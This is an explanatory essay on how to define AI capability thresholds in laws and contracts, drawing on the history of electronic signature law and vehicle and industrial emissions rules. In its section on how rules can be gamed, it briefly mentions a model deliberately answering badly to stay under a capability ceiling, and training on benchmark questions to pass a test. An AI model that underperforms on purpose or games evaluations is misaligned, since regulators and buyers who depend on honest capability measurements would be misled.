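# Specifying required AI capability levels in rules without naming particular models

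## What a capability rule must define, and why model names go out of date

A capability rule is a law, regulation or contract term whose application depends on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. Governments write such rules to place extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and buyers write them to exclude models too weak for the job. In both cases, someone must be able to tell whether the rule covers a particular model. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, when nobody can tell, cautious companies do more than the law requires, others break it by accident, and the public is harmed by more litigation and weaker protection.

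Model names are a poor way to specify which model a rule refers to, because of how developers release models.

### Models, versions and successors

A model is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by running a training program over text, images and other data. After training, software uses those numbers to answer questions, write code or summarise documents. Developers sell models in families. A version is one release within a family, such as Claude Opus 4.7, and its successor is the developer's next model meant to do the same work better.

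A list of named models can go out of date within weeks. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way dated 15 May 2026, listed seven frontier models, meaning the most advanced of their time. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The entries from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek also dated from April, so a list drawn up on 1 April could have included at most two of the seven. Four weeks after the memo, the US Commerce Department issued an export order against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, neither of which was on the memo's list.

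A name can also fail to identify the abilities a rule is meant to cover. Sexton distinguishes models from agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, which connect a model to software tools so that it can operate a computer. A company can swap the model inside such a product and keep the product's name, so a rule that names the product can cover different abilities from one month to the next. Naming the model instead leaves out whatever abilities the tools add.

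### Floors and ceilings

A capability floor is the minimum ability a model must have before someone may buy, approve or use it. For example, a hospital sets a floor when its tender for a model to summarise patient records requires a certain accuracy. A capability ceiling is a level above which restrictions or extra duties begin. California's SB 53 sets a ceiling in this sense because it places safety duties on developers of models above a set amount of training computation, though it does not forbid anyone to exceed that amount.

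When technology improves but a rule's threshold stays fixed, a minimum becomes too easy to meet and a maximum becomes too strict. The law scholar Bennett Moses gives an example of the first problem in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). Some state legislatures in the American West wanted cattle to roam the open range, so they allowed farmers to claim for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence. The legislatures intended the expense of fencing a large tract to be a deterrent. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, so farmers met the requirement and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

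A fixed threshold eventually applies to ordinary products. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and legislators had a handful of models in mind. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

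An outdated ceiling will probably be noticed sooner than an outdated floor, because the companies burdened by it will complain. When a floor is so outdated that every supplier qualifies, none has a reason to object, and the buyer may believe for years that the clause still screens out bad products.

Both of these are fixed thresholds. A relative threshold is set at some distance from the best current products and moves with them. This prevents the drift, but developers can no longer be sure where next year's threshold will be. A relative threshold may also be wrong for a floor. If the hospital needs only 95% accuracy, it benefits when every model reaches 95%, and a floor that keeps rising with the best models just makes it pay for ability it doesn't need.

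### Four kinds of definition

The hospital could write its requirement in four ways.

A hospital could ask for GPT-5.5. Anyone can check compliance with this name-based definition in a minute, but it excludes an equally good rival and ties the hospital to a product from April 2026. Adding "or its successor" helps less than it seems to, because the supplier decides which later product gets the name.

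A compute-based definition would classify models by how much arithmetic went into training them. This total, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. Regulators like this measure because it is objective, hard to manipulate, and possible for developers to estimate before training starts. These advantages help the hospital little, because it would have to rely on the developer for the figure, and a huge training run doesn't guarantee good summaries of patient records.

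Under a benchmark-based definition, the hospital would require a certain score on a specified test, such as 90% on 500 old records for which doctors have written reference summaries. This comes much closer to what the hospital wants, but the test is only as good as its records. If they all come from a surgical ward, the score is weak evidence of how well a system summarizes psychiatric records.

The hospital could instead specify the result, requiring that a doctor who reads the summary learn of every allergy and every current prescription in the record, whatever software produced the summary. This functional definition would outlast any model, and a product with no AI could meet it. Someone still has to decide whether a given product achieves the result, which in practice means testing it, so functional definitions tend to rely on a benchmark. But the hospital can replace that test without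 changing the requirement.

### Proxies and their errors

Model names, compute totals and test scores are proxies, which are easy to check and stand in for what the drafter cares about. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions layered like this are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Drafters still need proxies because risk is even harder to measure than capability, although defining the category directly by risk would exempt models that are highly capable but demonstrably harmless.

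Every proxy is over-inclusive, covering some cases the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusive, missing some that it was. Lawyers' standard example is a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, it becomes over-inclusive when somebody builds a silent car. For under-inclusion, Bennett Moses points to the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Digital copying was then done on tape, but it moved to the internet, where the Act did not apply and copyright owners received no compensation under it.

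Drafters knowingly accept some error to keep a rule clear or to get a compromise passed. Bennett Moses distinguishes this from error that new technology introduces later, which nobody chose and which upsets whatever balance the drafters had struck.

A compute-based ceiling can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. More and more harmless models exceed it, while more efficient training lets developers reach the same ability below it. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one, for instance by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's outputs. Two models of identical ability may therefore fall under different rules. The Center for Data Innovation describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and under-inclusion as leaving potentially dangerous systems outside the rules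 meant for them.

### Precise rules, open standards and neutral wording

Lawyers already describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to guess what they require and each adjudicator has to work it out. People can look up a rule more easily, so their conduct is more likely to match it. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or very elaborate.

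Name-based and compute-based definitions are rules, and so is a benchmark once its test and pass mark are fixed. A functional definition starts out as a standard. Kaplow's account of costs implies that a precise rule is worth the expense of writing if it settles many cases before it expires. Quick turnover of models makes rules expire sooner, which favours standards. However, a developer about to spend a large sum on a training run needs to know beforehand which duties will apply, and a standard whose content is decided later doesn't provide that information.

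The usual advice for writing law that lasts is to make it technology-neutral. Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people use the term "technology neutrality" in several divergent senses. The most useful, from Reed (2007), *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, is that legislation should define the objective without imposing or favouring a particular technology for reaching it. Functional definitions follow this advice, which faces two serious objections.

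A rule that avoids naming a technology can become too vague to follow. Bennett Moses starts from an imaginary law that every vehicle must have anti-lock brakes. Because this favours one technology, the drafter instead requires every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. That is fair to all existing brakes, but then a company builds a car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The car saves lives and fails the test. The drafter can choose a more general goal, such as no harmful collisions with stationary objects, but a stranger invention will make that unsuitable too. The most general rule would be a duty to preserve human life, which is fair to every future technology, but a car maker could not work out from it what to build. Bennett Moses advises legislating at the highest-level goal that still works in practice and leaving the details to an agency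 that can revise them. That level varies by subject, and she thinks limits on market power work well at a very general one.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the same tension as a trade-off between making law last and giving people legal certainty. The right balance depends partly on how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need that certainty. Koops recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. Uncertainty also affects some companies more than others. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that a small company can easily follow an instruction to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will satisfy a performance standard. Some regulations address this by giving examples of technologies that comply.

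The other objection is that neutral wording can hide an assumption about how people will use a technology. Reed found that four European Union directives on information technology were largely neutral about technology but went wrong because each contained such an assumption. The directive on electronic money covered value "stored on an electronic device". Its drafters pictured a chip card that people would carry like cash, but PayPal, which became the largest payment service outside the banks, held customers' funds in its own accounts and moved them by book-keeping entries. The databases directive protected makers who had invested in "obtaining" a database's contents. In 2004 the European Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data did not count, so the British Horseracing Board, which generated its own racing data, lost its protection. Reed says this was the opposite of what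 the legislators had wanted.

Compute thresholds seem open to the same criticism. A threshold based on the number of training operations doesn't name a company or type of model, but it relies on the assumption that ability comes from training. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, while they work out each answer.

### Five questions for any capability rule

These difficulties come down to five questions, which apply as well to a car's exhaust or a signature as to an AI model.

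1. What does the rule measure? It may be a name, an input such as compute, a score or a result. The further this lies from the drafter's real concern, the more room there is for over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

2. Who measures it? Developers know their own training compute, and outsiders mostly have to take their word or estimate. A hospital can run its own test on its own records, if it has the staff.

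3. When can they measure it? Developers can estimate compute before training, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that capabilities generally become measurable only once the model exists. A capability test can therefore govern a model's release far more easily than its development. The hospital, which is buying a finished product, loses nothing by this.

4. How does the line move? A rule needs an updating mechanism, a procedure for changing the threshold or the test without rewriting everything else. Speed is a problem even when the legislature hands this job to an agency. In the United States the normal process of proposing a regulation, taking public comments and publishing the final text lasts from several months to several years, although agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause. Lawsuits are another obstacle. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined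 a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference. Courts now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them, so a redrawn line is easier to challenge unless Congress has explicitly told the agency to draw it.

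5. How could someone game it? A supplier can rename a product to escape a name-based rule, or distil a large model into a small one to stay under a compute line. It can train on the test questions to pass a benchmark, or deliberately answer badly to stay below a ceiling. With a functional definition the opportunity lies in the conditions of the test: a supplier who gets to choose which patient records the hospital tries out will choose short, tidy ones.

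## How electronic signature law moved from a prescribed technology to a functional test

When contracts began to move from paper to computers, legislators had to decide what would count as a signature. Utah's law, the first of its kind, prescribed a technology, and the state repealed it eleven years later. Most later lawmakers described what a signature has to achieve and left the technology open.

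Lawyers came to distinguish digital signatures from electronic signatures. A digital signature is a particular technology that relies on cryptography. An electronic signature is anything electronic that serves as a signature, including a name typed at the end of an email.

### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah's Act became law on 9 March 1995. It gave legal force to signatures made with public-key cryptography, which Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*, explains with two imaginary correspondents, Alice and Bob. Alice signs a document for Bob like this:

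1. Alice's software generates a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. The software runs the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A different text will almost certainly give a different fingerprint.
3. The software encrypts the fingerprint with Alice's private key. The result is the signature, and she sends it along with the document.
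4. Bob's software decrypts the signature with Alice's public key, calculates the document's fingerprint afresh and compares the two. If they match, someone holding Alice's private key signed the document, and nobody has altered it since.

A forger could still generate a key pair and publish the public key under Alice's name. To prevent this, the Act relied on certification authorities, businesses that check a person's identity and issue a certificate linking that person to a public key. A state agency, the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, vouched for these authorities.

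To get a licence under the Act, an authority generally had to post a financial guarantee, use secure computer systems and hire staff who knew the Act's requirements. It also had to undergo a yearly audit. The 1995 text reserved licences for Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies, but the legislature dropped this restriction a year later. Licensing was voluntary, and other kinds of signature could still be valid under general law. However, the Act's presumptions, which made a signature easier to prove in court, applied only if a licensed authority vouched for it.

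Utah's statute did not specify an algorithm. The 1995 text let the Division approve public-key systems and make rules about suitable algorithms, and the 1996 version instead let it review software and publish reports. The algorithm could therefore change without a new law, but changing the system of key pairs, certificates and licensed authorities would require one.

### Why hardly anyone used it

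According to Biddle, more than ten states were preparing their own digital signature laws by 1996. But Utah itself had no licensed authority until 19 November 1997 (Jueneman, 1997, *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*). The licence went to a subsidiary of Zions First National Bank, according to American Banker's *utah licenses zions unit for digital id*.

Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, judged that internet contracts relying on these certificates were "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". Public-key cryptography was working well in the background of web browsing, but almost nobody wanted it for signing contracts. Winn cites a report that the company VeriSign had installed more than 25,000 server certificates, which identify a website's computer to visitors, at financial institutions since 1998, but only about 345 client certificates, which identify users.

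According to Winn, the word "signature" had misled people. The mathematics of a digital signature proves that somebody used Alice's key, but not that the person was Alice. A signature is also only one kind of evidence that a person meant to be bound, and many contracts don't need one. Companies that already dealt with each other could agree on their own procedures.

Consumers seem to have had little reason to give up credit cards, which were simpler, for digital certificates. Udell (2002) observed in *Utah's PKI experiment* that online commerce ran on credit cards, with the cardholder's liability capped at $50, and that sellers wrote off fraud as a business cost because they didn't want to burden customers with another registration. Under Utah's Act, a person who accepted a certificate had to take reasonable care of the private key, and Biddle warned that the potential losses had no upper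 limit.

Utah retreated from its digital signature law in stages. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) turned the state's duty to act as a certification authority into an option. Utah also adopted a technology-neutral statute that year, which left it with two signature laws. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005) didn't mind the plan to repeal the older law, "since it's not being used", but thought the state could still make digital signatures work by issuing one with every driver's licence. The repeal took effect on 1 May 2006. For notaries, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* uses the neutral statute's definition of an electronic signature.

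The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the Act's downfall to its conflict with the newer neutral laws and to the technology's failure to catch on in Utah. The lack of users was probably the more important cause, because a system that thousands of businesses depended on would have had defenders. Windley's proposal suggests that the Act might have done better if the state had issued the keys itself. Even so, the Act relied on the legislature's guess about how people would want to sign things, and no agency had the power to correct it.

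### Defining a signature by its functions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for countries to adopt, took a different approach in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The drafters asked what each paper requirement was for and accepted any electronic method that served that purpose. The guide in UNCITRAL (1999) calls this functional equivalence.

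A handwritten signature can identify a person, prove that the person took part in the signing, connect the person with the text, show an intention to be bound, or show that the person was in a certain place at a certain time. The drafters chose identifying the person and indicating approval of the content as the basic functions. Under article 7, an electronic method satisfies a legal requirement for a signature if it does both and is "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose".

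The guide lists fourteen factors for judging reliability, including the size of the transaction, trade custom, insurance against unauthorised messages and the cost of other methods. A typed name might therefore be enough to order printer paper but not to sell a factory. The drafters considered writing detailed electronic substitutes for each type of signature but decided against it because that risked tying the law to "a given state of technical development".

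In 2001 UNCITRAL added a second model law, which kept the reliability test and put more specific provisions beneath it. Article 6 of the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002) treats a signature as reliable if it meets these criteria:

- the data used to create it, such as a private key, belong to the signer and nobody else;
- the signer alone controlled those data at the time of signing;
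- any later change to the signature is detectable;
- any later change to the document is detectable too, where the signature is meant to guarantee the text.

A signer whose signature fails these criteria can still prove its reliability in another way. Article 7 of the same law lets a country appoint a body to decide which signatures qualify, as long as its decisions are consistent with recognised international standards. The country can then update its list of accepted methods without amending the law.

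UNCITRAL reused the formula in a later model law on electronic transferable records, the digital counterparts of documents such as bills of lading. Under that law, the method must be "as reliable as appropriate" for its function.

### The American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute for US states, puts even less into the definition. It defines an electronic signature as "an electronic sound, symbol, or process" that accompanies a record and that a person adopts with the intent to sign. It sets no level of reliability. If Alice denies that the signature is hers, Bob has to prove that it is, using whatever evidence he has, which may include the security of the method.

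Congress used nearly the same definition in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000. Under E-SIGN, nobody may deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. A state can displace this federal rule by enacting the official version of UETA. It can also write its own procedures, but these must not require a specific technology or give one greater legal status than others. The ban on favoring one technology matters most for laws like Utah's, which let people sign in other ways but gave one technology an advantage in court.

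E-SIGN bars states from favouring a particular signature technology in their general law, but lets them require one when they buy software. The distinction is sensible because a purchasing rule binds only the state and its suppliers, and officials can change it in the next tender. A drafter setting a capability floor for a government contract can be equally specific.

Winn defended UETA for not specifying a technology, arguing that standards bodies and contracting parties know the market and can adapt faster than a legislature. Udell was at first dismayed that E-SIGN gave no guidance on keys or certification authorities. He came to accept that governments shouldn't prescribe such things, but then admitted that he kept changing his mind.

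### Europe's layers

The European Union combined a general rule with a privileged category. Directive 1999/93/EC prevented courts from rejecting a signature merely because it was electronic, and gave the strongest legal effect to signatures that met stricter conditions. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 replaced the directive and set out the categories more clearly:

- A simple electronic signature is any electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name.
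- An advanced electronic signature is uniquely linked to the signer, identifies the signer, relies on data under the signer's sole control and reveals any later change to the document.
- A qualified electronic signature is an advanced one that also depends on a certificate from an approved provider and on a certified device for creating signatures.

A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. Each member state keeps a public list of the providers it has approved. Adobe, which sells signing software, says in its help page *European Union Trusted Lists* that a provider must be listed with active qualified status before its services carry this legal effect.

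None of these definitions names an algorithm. An annex to eIDAS requires the signing device to protect the signature against forgery "using currently available technology", so the requirement becomes stricter as forgers' tools improve. Standards bodies publish the details, including recommended algorithms and key lengths. A 2024 amendment to the regulation requires the European Commission to designate technical standards by set deadlines in several cases where doing so had been optional.

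| Layer | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Qualified signatures equal handwritten ones; courts may not reject the others just for being electronic | EU legislators |
| Functional requirements | Link to the signer, sole control, detectable changes, protection against forgery | EU legislators |
| Designated standards | Technical documents against which to check certificates and devices | European Commission |
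| Algorithms | Recommended methods and key lengths | Standards bodies |
| Trusted lists | Approved providers | National authorities |

The upper layers are not completely technology-neutral. The regulation itself requires certificates and approved providers for qualified signatures, so a method of proving identity without them could not qualify until legislators amended the regulation. Such a method could still serve as a simple or advanced signature.

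### What a broken algorithm would change

Events in December 2026 offer a test of this design. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms built to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed faster migration the same day in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

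Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards. They did not say which algorithms are affected, so the public cannot tell whether the weaknesses concern signatures.

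If attackers could work out private keys from public ones in an algorithm widely used for European signatures, standards bodies would withdraw their recommendation of the algorithm or set a final date for its use. The Commission would update any designated standard that relied on it. Providers would have to revoke the affected certificates and issue new ones, and people would need devices or software that used a different algorithm.

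If a signature algorithm were broken, the rule that a qualified signature equals a handwritten one would stay the same, as would the definitions of the three categories. A device that used the algorithm would fail the regulation's existing requirement to protect against forgery with currently available technology. In the United States, the definitions in UETA and E-SIGN would not change, though Bob would find it harder to prove that Alice had made a particular signature.

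Old contracts are a harder problem, because a forger could now produce a signature that appeared to date from years earlier. UNCITRAL's wording helps a little, because the test is whether the method *was* appropriate, and one of the fourteen factors is how widely the industry accepted the method when the parties agreed on it and when they sent the message. A later discovery wouldn't automatically make an honest signature legally inadequate, but it would weaken the evidence that it was genuine. Under eIDAS, approved preservation services can keep old signatures trustworthy after the original technology expires, for example by adding new timestamps before an algorithm fails.

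Utah's Act might have survived this test too, because post-quantum signatures also use a public and a private key and so would have fit the Act's scheme. The December episode supports keeping algorithms out of statutes, which Utah had already done, but it is not evidence about Utah's larger mistake of prescribing a whole way of doing business.

Writing a post-quantum algorithm into law as the permanent answer would also be unwise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems. A statute that prescribed HAWK would have needed an amendment, whereas a standards body could have dropped the scheme.

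Whoever maintains a technical list also needs to know when to change it. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler attacks can require expert review. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their December methods, so a standards body without access to those methods would have to rely on the companies or on governments.

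Changing the list is also much quicker than changing the computers. Both companies are rushing migrations they had expected to take several more years, but they still don't aim to finish until the first half of 2027. A layered law avoids adding a legislative delay to that work.

### Certainty in court

The main objection to a functional test is that people may not know whether a signature is good enough until a judge rules on it. For example, Alice might regret a contract with Bob and argue that her typed name wasn't reliable enough for such a large deal, while admitting that she typed it. Because the judge has fourteen factors to weigh, Bob can't be sure of winning, even though neither of them disputes that Alice signed.

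UNCITRAL later closed part of this gap. A paper by its secretariat describes an alternative that only requires showing that the method did in fact identify the signer and indicate approval. This stops Alice from escaping on a technicality, but it doesn't help much if she denies having signed.

Presumptions provide more certainty in advance. LegaCarta's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Signatures* describes the 2001 text as creating a presumption that a signature meeting the technical criteria is equivalent to a handwritten one. The other side can still present evidence that the signature is unreliable, which would matter if researchers broke an algorithm before the official list was updated. In the EU, a company that uses a qualified signature knows before signing that it will satisfy a legal requirement for a handwritten one. In Kaplow's terms, the law sets a standard for everyone and offers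 a precise rule to those willing to meet extra requirements in exchange for certainty.

This reply is convincing for signatures, but the certainty requires supervisors, audits and approved providers, much of the same system that Utah built and hardly anyone used. European law is better in that it also protects people who don't use the system, whereas in Utah before 2000 they had to rely on whatever protection general law provided. American states have less room to copy the European design, because E-SIGN bans giving one technology greater legal status, which would probably rule out a privileged category for signatures based on certificates.

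### Where AI capability differs

The function of a signature was unusually easy to define. People have long used signatures to show who they are and what they approve, and that purpose stayed the same when the technology changed. Signing methods vary in reliability, but the question they help settle, whether a particular person approved a particular document, is close to yes-or-no. Drafters could also compare new methods with the familiar handwritten signature.

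AI capability covers many tasks and comes in degrees, so a requirement that a model be "capable of summarising patient records" doesn't settle which kinds of record it must handle or how many mistakes are acceptable. In the lower layer, a signature algorithm can stay on its list until someone finds a weakness or computers become fast enough to defeat it, but a test of AI ability can become useless simply because models improve. An agency could not choose a sensible replacement test unless the law already specified which tasks matter and how well a model must perform them.

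## How emissions rules set limits, test them and raise them

Car emissions, like AI capabilities, vary by degree, so a law that requires cleaner cars needs a numerical limit, a way to measure emissions and a date by which cars must comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally sets the required result and lets manufacturers choose the equipment, according to EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance*. Some parts of the Clean Air Act let the agency require results that no product yet achieves, an approach called technology forcing. Other parts base the limit on what the best performers in an industry already achieve.

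### A limit that cars could not yet meet

On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. The hydrocarbon limit would fall from 4.1 grams per mile to 0.41, and the carbon monoxide limit from 34 to 3.4. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile one model year later. Each car had to stay within its limits for 50,000 miles.

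Earlier law tied the limits to feasible technology, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. If they had, basing the limit on the best car on the market would have let the carmakers set it themselves.

The Act allowed the EPA's administrator to suspend the limits for one year if suspension was essential to the public interest, the manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them, they had shown that the technology was unavailable, and a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise. Five manufacturers applied for a suspension in spring 1972. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused, and four of them went to court.

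His evidence was thin. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, manufacturers and their suppliers had reported on about 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had met them after 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted how the cars would perform:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

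A factor above 1 means the exhaust gets dirtier as the car ages. The Academy had used 2.5. For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA used an average of 0.80, which implied the cars would get cleaner, and it never explained why. A car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail badly with the Academy's, at 0.75.

The judges agreed that the agency could rely on a forecast, but said it had to show that its method was reliable. They also compared the harm that each possible mistake could cause. An unnecessary one-year delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits were already much lower than the emissions of uncontrolled cars. Enforcing an impossible limit could halt production in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. In February 1973 they sent the case back to Ruckelshaus.

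He granted the year's delay on 11 April. His decision, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set weaker interim limits for the country and stricter ones for California. He expected the California limits to require a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system where metals such as platinum help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. California bought about a tenth of new US cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters for that market before fitting them to cars nationwide.

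### What the 1970 limits achieved

Converters spread well beyond California. General Motors put them on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation. But Congress postponed the original limits in 1974, the EPA added another year in 1975, and Congress postponed them again in 1977. The table shows limits in grams per mile from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

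| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original plan for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975, as applied | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit six years late and the nitrogen oxide limit eighteen years late. Even in 1981 and 1982, waivers let roughly a third of petrol cars emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide.

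Some of this delay was unnecessary. In 1976 Volvo presented a car that met all the original limits, with 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. Its three-way converter broke down all three pollutants, and an oxygen sensor kept the mixture of air and fuel within the narrow range this required. A General Motors vice president had called the technology "a theoretical possibility" the year before. Dexter attributes Volvo's effort partly to rising Swedish labour costs and a strong currency, which hurt its American sales and gave it a reason to compete on technology.

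Industry researchers identified converters as the most promising approach in 1957, and California certified three designs as practical in 1964, but carmakers met the state's limits by other means. They put converters into mass production only after the 1970 Act, which is decent evidence that the law made a difference, although its timetable was wrong. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

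### Penalties that companies believe

A manufacturer faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits. Fines on that scale threatened a company that sold millions of cars with closure, but the D.C. Circuit wrote that the government would "undoubtedly never" use its power to shut the industry down. A company that believed this could spend little on research and wait for Congress to relax the limits.

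Chrysler may have done this. Chen and colleagues report that it spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the way an agency implements such a rule strongly affects which technologies emerge. They had earlier suggested that Chrysler held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act, according to a 2008 book quoted in Hudson's *Regulator credibility*. Chrysler's motive is hard to prove, and as the smallest of the three companies it also had less to invest.

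Relaxing a limit late also hurts the companies that prepared to meet it. Ford had concentrated on the type of catalyst that the EPA considered most effective, while General Motors had first favored another. The judges predicted that if one of the big companies failed to meet the limit in 1974, the government would probably relax it to whatever that company could manage. Ford would then have paid for equipment that the law no longer required and that made its cars drive worse. Ruckelshaus reduced this danger by announcing the delay early and keeping a demanding limit in California. A penalty small enough for the government to impose might have reduced it further.

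### Limits taken from the best plants

Congress used a different method for toxic pollutants from factories and power stations. Under the 1970 law the EPA had to work out a safe level for each pollutant, and in twenty years it listed only eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). Since 1990 the agency has started from what plants already achieve:

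1. It groups similar plants into a category.
2. It collects emissions data, partly through questionnaires, and ranks the plants.
3. It averages the results of the best 12%, or of the best five plants if the category has fewer than 30.
4. This average becomes the weakest limit it may set for existing plants, whatever the cost. It can go further after weighing costs. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant.

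In a category of 200 plants, the minimum is the average of the best 24. Unless all 24 perform identically, some of them fall short of that average, so even good plants may have to improve.

This minimum, which the EPA calls a floor, is a relative threshold only when the agency calculates it. The EPA must review each standard every eight years and revise it "as necessary", but its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) cites court rulings that the agency need not recalculate the floor. Any change to the limit therefore depends on the agency's judgment about technology and cost.

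For coal-fired power stations, that judgment has changed with the presidency. The rule limits soot as a proxy for toxic metals such as lead and nickel, because equipment that catches soot also catches most of the metals and one test is cheaper than many. The EPA set the limit at 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in 2012, kept it in 2020, cut it to 0.010 in 2024 and restored 0.030 in February 2026. Technology had not got worse since 2024, but the agency now judged that the 2024 limit cost too much for the small health risk that remained. It estimated that repealing that limit and two related changes would save $670 million over ten years. One of those changes had required continuous soot monitors, and plants may again choose quarterly tests instead.

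The president can also exempt plants. NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation’s Dirtiest Coal Plants* counts 148 generating units at 68 plants, more than a third of the US coal fleet, that received two extra years to meet the 2024 rule. Oil and Gas Watch reported that in July 2026 the president exempted 20 more chemical plants from a separate rule, after exempting 53 the year before. Environmental groups challenged the coal repeal in court on 30 March 2026 with Earthjustice's *Petition for Review* (2026). The Senate voted against taking up a resolution to overturn the repeal.

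To set industrial emissions limits in the European Union, a European Commission bureau in Seville first collects measurements from plants. Governments, companies and environmental groups use this data to negotiate a reference document describing the best available techniques for an industry. A technique counts as available only if the industry can afford it. The Commission then adopts the document's main conclusions as binding law, including the ranges of emissions that good plants achieve. For large existing boilers burning pulverised hard coal, the 2017 conclusions set a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of exhaust gas, averaged over a year. A plant may use any technique that keeps it within the range.

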